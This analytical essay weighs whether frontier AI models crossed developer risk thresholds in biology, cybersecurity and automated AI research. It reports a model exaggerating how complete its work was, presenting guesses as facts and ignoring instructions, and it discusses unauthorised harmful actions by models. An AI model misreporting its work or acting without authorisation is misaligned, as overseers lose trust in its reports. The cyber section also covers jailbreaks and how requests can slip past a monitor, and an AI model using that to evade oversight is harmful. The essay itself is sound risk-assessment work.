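If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan were likely to be more careful at the bench as well. Better cloning advice also would not have changed the main result much. Even if everyone had succeeded at cloning, at most 18% of the group with models would have completed all three tasks, because only 18% managed to produce the virus, for which the researchers supplied the DNA.

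Novices were also not very good at getting help from the models. Two-fifths never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. Hong and colleagues note that an expert can ask a precise question and spot a bad answer, while a novice may not know what to ask next. Written tests don't measure this difficulty because experts write the questions. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so encouraging novices to ask more would not necessarily have helped.

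### What is known about 2026 models

There appears to be no published controlled trial in which novices used 2026 models in a laboratory. The closest substitute is work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. The newer models also cope much better with badly written questions. Both changes should help novices in particular, and the researchers suggest that future trials could find more uplift.

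Models did less well on *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tested whether they could design complete cloning experiments. The best one, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% and produced an acceptable procedure 27% of the time. With ten attempts at each of 50 such tasks, it solved 36 (72%) at least once. However, its failed plans typically looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew the work could see the mistakes. A novice would therefore end up with an acceptable plan closer to 27% of the time than 72%, unless they had the time and materials to try every plan.

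Robots could eventually make manual skill less important. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers had a model write instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of harmless DNA. The model corrected its coding errors after seeing the error messages, and the robot completed the assembly in all three attempts. A model directing a robot can therefore sometimes replace a person pipetting by hand. But researchers ran the experiment, which tested one routine procedure in a laboratory that already had the robot, so it doesn't show what a novice could do alone.

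### Whether high test scores mean real help

The dispute over the early threshold is largely about how to infer what people could do with AI help from a model's test scores. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* cited such results in warning that AI could turn amateurs into capable threat actors. It argued that dangerous work used to require years of training under experts, and that a model that answers practical questions better than those experts could replace some of that training.

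The laboratory trial is the best evidence that high test scores are a poor guide to the size of the uplift. Experts knew how well the models did on tests and still predicted far more uplift than the trial found. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes a review of how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. High scores still make uplift more likely, since a model that gives wrong advice can't help much.

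A sceptic can therefore argue that nobody has shown that a model has crossed the early biology threshold. The threshold requires that a model significantly help novices make a weapon, and the only large trial of novices doing comparable laboratory work found no significant help. The trials that found large effects measured answers and plans, and in Anthropic's own trial every plan had critical failures.

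Anthropic's own standard also supports the sceptic. The company based its threshold of 2.8 on an analysis of real-world risk. To be cautious, it applied a similar threshold to written plans, though it called them much weaker evidence. In the laboratory trial, the upper end of the confidence interval for the core tasks was 2.62, below the threshold. If we accept 2.8 as the threshold, the models of mid-2025 were probably in the acceptable range for laboratory work.

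I think this case is convincing for a narrow claim about those models, but people who think the danger is real have several good replies. One is that the trial covered only part of the process. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and models may help with both. They also did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project, which would have been harder. We can't tell from the trial whether a model would help more or less over the whole process.

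Another reply, made in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), is that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The paper draws on its authors' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years. The cell culture results fit this view, but the low success rates in virus production don't. A determined attacker could also spend much longer than eight weeks and recruit someone with more experience.

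The trial tested models that are now more than a year old, which is the most important reply to the sceptic. Active Site calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025. Because the trial was underpowered, its null result doesn't prove that even those models were safe, and it is much weaker evidence about Astra or Mythos 5.2. The sceptic can fairly answer that the claim that newer models are better is inferred from the same sort of tests that misled the forecasters last time. The transcript analysis makes that inference stronger than it was in 2025, because it identifies specific model mistakes that held novices back and that newer models no longer make. A repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift, at least in cloning, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to count as "significant" or "meaningful" help.

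For now, it makes sense for developers to treat their models as past the early threshold without claiming to have shown that they are. Running the trial again would provide more evidence, and METR proposes repeating it every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, but METR says finding people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money. Even with a trial every six months, developers would often have to decide on safeguards before they had results, since four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running.

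## Cybersecurity: from the first safeguards to OpenAI's highest level

Dangerous abilities are easier to test in cybersecurity than in biology. Researchers can give a model a real browser on an isolated computer and see whether it breaks in, but they can't ask novices to make a real biological weapon, so the evidence in cybersecurity is more direct. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra meets Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, in cybersecurity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said this of any model in biology.

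### Seven months from High to Critical

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, which specialised in programming, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The first general-purpose model followed in March, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

In April, Anthropic restricted access to its new Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability, although its policy has no cybersecurity threshold. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them secure their software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

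Breaking into software requires finding a flaw and then exploiting it to gain some control over the computer. A model that is much better only at exploiting flaws is most dangerous where someone else has already found one, for example when a fix is public but many users haven't installed it. A model that is also better at finding flaws can attack even fully updated systems.

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before Astra, could find flaws and build parts of exploits, but OpenAI kept it at High because it couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. A hardened target has extra defences that limit what an attacker can do with a flaw. Browsers, for instance, run code from web pages in a sandbox, a restricted environment cut off from the rest of the computer.

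Astra did better. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. On September 1, with more evidence, it concluded that Astra meets the threshold.

### Two ways to reach Critical

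A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, "without human intervention", it can find zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them, covering "all severity levels". The second is that it can plan "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" and carry them out from start to finish when given "only a high level desired goal".

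The exploit condition covers making tools that break into software. The attack condition covers getting through a whole defended system by any means, which might involve stolen passwords or badly configured servers and no new software flaw. OpenAI didn't specify which condition Astra met, but its best examples concern new exploits, so the exploit condition deserves the closest look.

### Astra's benchmark results

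OpenAI first had to replace most of its tests. Models had saturated the two it had used to assess High capability, so it retired them and adopted four public benchmarks and two internal ones.

The most widely reported result is Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench. This benchmark has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, the last of which is the ability to run arbitrary code. Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested.

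The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, partly because of how the test is scored. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full credit. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 56% of the time on each flaw will fail all five attempts at a given flaw less than 2% of the time (0.44⁵ ≈ 0.016), so it has about an even chance of a perfect score on all 41 flaws (0.984⁴¹ ≈ 0.51).

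The more serious problem is contamination, because the flaws were old enough that Astra's training data could have included descriptions of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different one it recalled from 2024. This skill is useful to an attacker facing outdated software, but it is little evidence of how Astra would do against software with no publicly known flaws.

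OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra gained the ability to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far less output. Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. These are better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra couldn't have remembered flaws that nobody had reported.

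Astra did much worse on ExploitGym, which has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports a score of 42.4%. ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress. A judge also rejects any exploit that uses a flaw other than the intended one, so the trick that worked for Astra on ExploitBench would have counted as a failure.

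Sandbox Bench comes closer to what the exploit condition describes. OpenAI built it from 22 pieces of software similar to those in its own internal systems, and all but one of the flaws involved are zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the 22, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. Astra's 10 were four of the five runtimes (programs that run other programs), five of the 14 file parsers and one of the three proxies that control outgoing internet traffic. In OpenAI's real systems, such software is the outer layer and has further barriers behind it, so the result doesn't show that Astra could escape from OpenAI's network.

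OpenAI also gave Astra to Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. The table shows the results that allow a direct comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs operate without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 | 1 |
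| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, in 226 challenges | 86 | 34 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks, in 10 challenges | 9 solved at least once | 6 solved at least once |

Astra is clearly much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular estimated that each successful solution also cost about a third as much, assuming the same price per token. But these gains don't establish that Astra has crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI needed to see what it could do against well-defended software in everyday use to determine that.

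### The browser and operating-system tests

OpenAI's security experts tested Astra on a widely used browser and on an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. They gave it a goal, the source code, standard research tools and web access, and let it run up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task) at once. The experts could monitor safety and check the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. OpenAI set these limits because in most AI-assisted security research a person points the model at promising code and redirects it when it gets stuck.

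Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the defences in the released product, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official stable release. This took another 12 hours. The finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file.

In less than 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened configuration of the operating system and developed an exploit that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. An attacker would need some access to the computer before using the exploit. OpenAI said on September 1 that Astra had combined multiple flaws in this attack, but wrote in the system card two days later that Astra had found several and used one. The difference hardly affects the verdict, but outsiders can't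 resolve it because OpenAI is withholding the product names and technical details while the flaws may remain unpatched.

These are the most important results in the assessment because Astra did the complete job on real products, from finding unknown flaws to exploiting them, and the experts weren't allowed to help with the research. If all 64 subagents had worked for the full 41 hours, the browser attack would have taken about 2,600 hours of model time. OpenAI didn't publish the cost, so we can't tell whether a small criminal group could afford to repeat it.

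### Whether Irregular's findings conflict with OpenAI's

Irregular's report sounds less alarming. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, some with attacks that used zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw would have let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Elite, the hardest category.

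This appears to contradict OpenAI, which had reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but the two companies may have meant different things by "hardened." "Fully hardened" could be a stricter standard than the official release of a browser, and neither company has published enough about its targets to compare them.

The test conditions also differed. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra web access, 64 subagents and as much as 41 hours. If Irregular allowed less time or computing power, it could easily have missed attacks that emerged under OpenAI's set-up. Elicitation often has this problem, which is a reason to give a success more weight than a failure when judging what a model can do at its best.

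Seven challenges is also a very small sample. A model that could solve one in ten challenges of this difficulty would still fail all seven about half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 48%). So Irregular's result is good evidence that Astra doesn't reliably defeat the strongest defences, but weak evidence that it can't ever defeat them.

Astra can probably break into well-defended software sometimes, given a lot of time and computing power, but often fails. That would make the findings compatible, but it is still a problem for OpenAI's verdict, because the exploit condition requires success in *many* hardened systems.

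### The exploit condition, word by word

The evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days is very strong. It did so in OpenAI's fresh V8 test, the browser, the operating system and Irregular's challenges. At least nine of its ten successes on Sandbox Bench also involved zero-days.

Taken literally, "all severity levels" requires exploits of minor flaws as well as devastating ones, and OpenAI hasn't sorted Astra's successes by severity. The sensible reading is that the model's exploits aren't limited to minor flaws. Astra meets that standard, because a flaw that gives complete control of a computer through its browser is about as severe as browser flaws get.

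OpenAI gives no number for "many". Astra has broken dozens of targets, counting all those in the benchmarks, but most were not fully hardened. OpenAI describes just two complete attacks on hardened products, the browser and the operating system. It says that its experts supervised "several" such evaluations but doesn't say how many targets Astra failed to break. Two successes in two attempts would suggest that many other products are vulnerable, while two in twenty would suggest that Astra had found the weak ones. The number of failures would therefore be better evidence than any benchmark score of whether Astra meets the exploit condition.

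The strongest evidence that Astra meets the "hardened" criterion comes from the browser's stable release, which had the defences that ordinary users rely on. The first copy lacked some of these defences by mistake, and restoring them delayed Astra by 12 hours but did not stop it. Irregular, however, found that fully hardened targets withstood attack.

Whether a browser is a "critical system" depends on what the phrase means. OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios are an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. Browsers and operating systems fit the first scenario well, because a flaw in one product exposes huge numbers of computers. But none of the successes OpenAI describes involved a power plant's controls or a payment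 network. Astra also had the source code of both products, which attackers often lack, although its near-perfect score at analysing programs without source code suggests that lacking it would not hinder Astra much.

Astra comes close to meeting the "without human intervention" requirement. People chose the targets, prepared the tools and, in the browser test, told Astra to try again on a different version. An attacker who knew nothing about browsers could give that last instruction, so it hardly counts as help.

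On a strict reading, then, OpenAI has shown that Astra can do what the exploit condition describes in a couple of important systems, but not in many. There is still a good argument for *treating* Astra as Critical, which is that a company shouldn't wait for a model to break many critical systems before adding safeguards. But OpenAI made the stronger claim that Astra *meets* the threshold. That claim is easier to support because the model has to satisfy only one of the two conditions.

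### Attacks on whole networks

OpenAI had less evidence on the attack condition when it reached its verdict. In Irregular's tests of long attacks, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, 32 percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Better evidence came on December 1, when AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it has built.

Designers of test networks usually leave a way in on purpose, so a model that searches long enough will find something. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network that had been through a security design review and had no planted way in. The models had to find one that AISI didn't know about, which comes quite close to a "novel strategy" against a hardened target.

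GPT-6 Astra solved the network in 11 of 12 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

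The results have three caveats. A mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. No security team was watching, whereas a real company might notice an intruder and shut the attack down. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what someone could do with stolen weights or a very good jailbreak, not what an ordinary customer can do.

The number of runs doesn't resolve the first two problems. Twelve successes in 12 runs show only that the model is reliable on this one network with nobody watching. One success on each of 12 different networks would have been much stronger evidence.

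The lack of defenders probably matters most. In Irregular's short exercises, Astra succeeded 100% of the time at exploiting flaws and simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evasion. If an intruder had to slip past defenders three times, with a 52% chance of success each time, only 14% of its attacks would go unnoticed (0.52³). A cheap attack that fails six times out of seven is still a serious threat if the attacker can try it on hundreds of companies. But a company with a good security team would be much safer than Zero Energy was.

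The attack condition mentions only "hardened targets", not defenders who respond. Taken at face value, AISI's results suggest that Astra meets this condition. OpenAI's verdict therefore looks better supported in December than it did in September.

### What the verdict required of OpenAI

OpenAI had to protect against people using Astra to attack hardened systems and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Because of the second danger, much of this work concerned development.

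In August, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. It encrypted the model's weights and monitored every use in which Astra could operate tools. Alerts paged staff who could stop the work. New versions had to pass alignment tests before employees could use them, and their use was restricted at first.

The two-week training pause was a response to the Hugging Face breach. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't learn about the breach until a week after it happened. That delay helps explain the emphasis on monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until August 28 and was still holding back some smaller ones on September 1.

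Astra came out on September 3, 27 days after OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical. OpenAI admits it delayed parts of the model's development and release, but it hasn't said when it would otherwise have released Astra, so the full length of the delay is unknown.

OpenAI released Astra with several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. On a set of jailbreaks designed to defeat earlier models, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some classifiers monitor patterns in the model's internal activity and pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI applies a stricter version of the model's rules to accounts that look risky. At launch, Astra would do defensive work such as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocked ordinary users from creating exploits with it.

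OpenAI then attacked these layers itself. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and it found new ones that got Astra to help with exploits. OpenAI added fixes and kept testing them. Four outside companies also searched for jailbreaks, with more information about the safeguards than customers have, and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

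Some gaps remain. The monitor for unauthorised actions runs while Astra works, so the model can do damage before the monitor stops it. Developers can also send Astra requests in a form that prevents the monitor from linking them together or pausing them automatically. OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. This is hard to catch because defenders also look for flaws in code.

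### The verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra

On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's finding that both meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI called them its most capable models yet for cybersecurity tasks, which Mowshowitz found unsurprising.

Sol's rating is more surprising. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22, also as a lower-cost alternative to Astra, and treated it only as High. Eight weeks later, its replacement was rated Critical. The ability appeared in OpenAI's best model in late summer and had reached its cheaper line by autumn. Other developers' models may not be far behind, and AISI expects to run its test on them as well.

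The safeguards didn't improve as steadily as the models' abilities. OpenAI found that both new models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and it adjusted their refusals for high-risk requests to compensate. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting this plainly but notes that the adjustment only partly solved the problem. Safeguards that worked for one Critical model may not work as well for the next, even if the developer carries them over unchanged.

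### What defenders gain

The ability to find flaws also helps the people who fix them. After the browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches, and then told the maintainers. Those products are likely to become safer as a result. Protection takes longer in biology, because a model that helps someone understand a virus doesn't protect people from it until someone develops, makes and distributes a vaccine.

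Defenders also have some natural advantages. They have the source code, can examine a program before anyone else has it, and can get the best models first if developers choose to provide them. Project Glasswing gave defenders this early access, as does Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers. With Daybreak Blue, the programme's access level for defensive work, Astra completed 92% of requests to show that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. It completed 76.9% of requests for authorised attack exercises, compared with 7.4% under the standard safeguards. In November, the company added a specialised model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents as a tool for finding and fixing flaws within limits that researchers set.

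The increase from 2.4% to 92% also shows how much defenders lose without special access. OpenAI expected its launch safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately wants. A large software company can apply for Daybreak and employ people to use it, while a hospital or a small town's water utility probably can't.

The value of a head start depends on whether defenders find the same flaws that attackers would. If a program has ten flaws and a model finds each one 80% of the time, defenders who run the model once and fix what it finds will leave about two flaws. An attacker who runs the same model once still has an 82.5% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.84¹⁰). If the defenders run it three times, the attacker's chance falls to about 6%.

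These invented numbers assume that each run is independent. If some flaws are easy for every model to find and others hard, a single run by the defenders would remove most of what an attacker could find. Either way, defenders do much better if they search thoroughly before releasing a program, and falling costs make that easier.

The strongest objection is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Someone has to write a patch, test it and get everyone to install it, and some industrial equipment runs for years without updates. A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit a flaw when it has the patch, as an attacker would on the day an update comes out. Astra's perfect score is inflated, but it also did well on the fresh flaws, so users probably have less time than before to install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes.

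In the long run, defenders could easily have the advantage, because a program has a limited number of flaws and each one fixed is gone for good. The danger is greatest in the next few years, while old software is still full of flaws that the new models can find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after AISI published its results. For most of them, that means installing updates faster and watching their networks more closely. Neither requires access to Astra, and close monitoring is the defence that Zero Energy lacked.

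## Automated AI research: a threshold developers say is not crossed

Evidence that a model speeds up a company's research is less direct than evidence in cybersecurity. A security tester can watch a model break into a computer, but evaluators of automated research have to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI. Anthropic kept finding its models below its threshold for automated research until November 9, 2026. The next day, it declared the threshold met based on its expectations. OpenAI has rated a model High for AI self-improvement, but not Critical.

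Automated AI research has a threshold because a model that speeds up work on its successors leaves less time for every other safeguard, even though faster research doesn't hurt anyone by itself. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automation compresses many years of AI progress into months. OpenAI's models took about seven months to go from High to Critical in cybersecurity. At twice the pace, the company would have had about three and a half months to prepare. Trials with human participants would take as long as before, so their results would describe models even further out of date.

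### What the thresholds require

Anthropic's threshold has two conditions, and meeting either is enough. The substitution condition requires models that could "fully substitute for all Research Scientists and Research Engineers at Anthropic" at no more than five times the cost. The acceleration condition requires a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of progress whose causes "likely relate" to automated AI research.

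Under the wording in force since July, "dramatic acceleration" means a doubling. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the baseline is the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and Anthropic can meet the condition by expecting a doubled pace, even if it hasn't yet observed one.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it helps produce new generations of models in "1/5th the wall-clock time" that equivalent progress took in 2024.

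The speed condition for Critical would give a very late warning. If a model generation took 20 weeks to develop in 2024, it would now have to take four to meet the condition. OpenAI would have built three new generations by the time it had seen 12 weeks of such progress. The threshold would be of little use unless the company recognised a superhuman researcher earlier.

### Anthropic's case that its models fell short

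Anthropic said in June that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, and in September it said the same of Mythos 5.1. Both times, its reasons were that it had seen no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and that no model was close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones.

The evidence on whether the model could replace human researchers came mostly from daily use. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 often presented guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, ignored important instructions, and kept trying things that weren't working. A model with these faults needs human supervision, even if it writes most of the code.

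Anthropic also built a test called CoBench from problems its engineers had solved. The model gets the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood at some past date, and has to find the cause of the problem. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

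I find this fairly convincing, but the substitution condition is so demanding that a model able to do the work of nine out of ten researchers still wouldn't meet it. The acceleration condition therefore matters more for early warning, and Anthropic's evidence on it was weaker.

That evidence included the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, which combines many benchmark results into one number. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had scored well above the earlier trend. Scores then rose more slowly, from 159.5 for Mythos 5 to 160.7 for Opus 5 and 162.0 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump, after which progress continued at the old pace from a higher starting point.

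A one-time jump is hard to tell apart from a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and this year it rises by 20. Next year it will rise by 10 again if a single breakthrough supplied the extra points, or by 20 if research has become twice as fast, but this year's data look the same in both cases. The scores are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, which is much wider than the gaps between the three models.

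Anthropic warned that its indicators lag as well. Ten months of research at the normal pace followed by two at triple that pace would average only 1.33 times the normal pace over the year. By August the company was seeing early signs of acceleration. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also had an unreleased model that appeared more powerful than Mythos.

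### Why much faster researchers may not double progress

Reported gains in individual productivity are much larger than a doubling. In an Anthropic survey about Mythos Preview, technical staff estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

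One reason for the gap is that people tend to report how much faster AI makes the tasks they use it for. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold productivity gain would make AI help worth as much as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passes, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely in April. If a researcher spends 60% of their time coding and AI makes the coding ten times faster, they get through their work only about 2.2 times as fast, because the other 40% takes as long as before.

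Even a true fourfold speed-up of researchers wouldn't quadruple progress. They also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance doesn't supply more of it. A simple model gives labour and compute equal importance:

progress = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

If compute is fixed, labour has to quadruple for the pace of progress to double, since 4^0.5 = 2. Doubling labour makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, and tripling it, 1.73 times. A company could therefore truthfully say that AI has tripled its researchers' output but has not crossed a threshold set at doubling the pace of progress.

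The exponents are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. Doubling progress would take a 2.7-fold increase in labour if the exponent for labour is 0.7, but a tenfold increase if it is 0.3.

Cotra argues that the speed-up of labour has to be larger still. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, and faster researchers directly help only with the algorithms. If algorithms and compute each normally supply half of all progress, and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). That takes nine times as much labour under the square-root rule.

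She estimates four to nine times for the start of a doubling, and raises this to about ten for today because researchers have used up the easier ideas. She calls this very uncertain. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast in the example above. The agreement is weak evidence, since the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack and the exponents could easily be wrong.

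### Tests of research ability

Developers can also test the skills that research requires. In OpenAI's tests for self-improvement, Astra solved about 32 of 41 bugs from real research, or 78%. Because the sample is small, the margin of error runs from roughly 63% to 88%. Finding such bugs is a large part of a research engineer's job, so the result is relevant to the High threshold. It is much weaker evidence about the Critical threshold, because someone had already found the cause of each bug, while a research scientist also has to decide which experiments are worth running when nobody knows the answer.

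METR's tests of Anthropic's models suggest that this difference matters. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, so METR couldn't use the tasks to measure the upper limit of its abilities. But on an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which metrics and information to focus on. METR thought it was roughly on trend and unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks.

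In September, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1 on a version of a competition in which entrants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, although METR thought its training might have targeted similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on an open-ended research report and a test of conceptual arguments. METR tentatively thinks that much of real AI research gives slower and more expensive feedback than these tests, and so requires more foresight and judgement.

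METR (2026) asked whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research from then on, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The answers can differ because a company could build a model at its usual pace and then speed up a great deal once its researchers start using it. A record of past progress wouldn't show that later acceleration.

METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 appeared on November 9, the same day as the model. METR (2026) called the model a substantial step up from Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this. METR was not paid for the work, and it drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit.

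However, the observations dated from September 23. METR had since learned much more from a longer investigation inside the company, and it referred readers there for a broader picture. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

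METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up a developer's research. METR looked at the company's pace over time rather than testing a model. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

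The data on unreleased models were especially useful. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR knew when each model had become available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, which are the ones models are best at. The table shows the main estimates.

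| Evidence | Pace compared with before | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it | Depends partly on evidence that outsiders can't see |
| Anthropic's capability index (AECI), main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score |
| The index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well |
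| Analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times | Open to two interpretations |
| One of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97 times | A single indicator from a private report |

The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that progress has doubled. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the figure from its own models would be more trustworthy. Brinsa also mentions a relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025, which would make any later speed-up look larger.

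The unreleased models, however, made a lasting acceleration look more plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that the later internal models rule this out, raising the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. "Rule out" is probably too strong given how much the estimate changes with the assumptions, but these data are the most important test of Anthropic's explanation that the jump happened only once.

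METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but it subjectively estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

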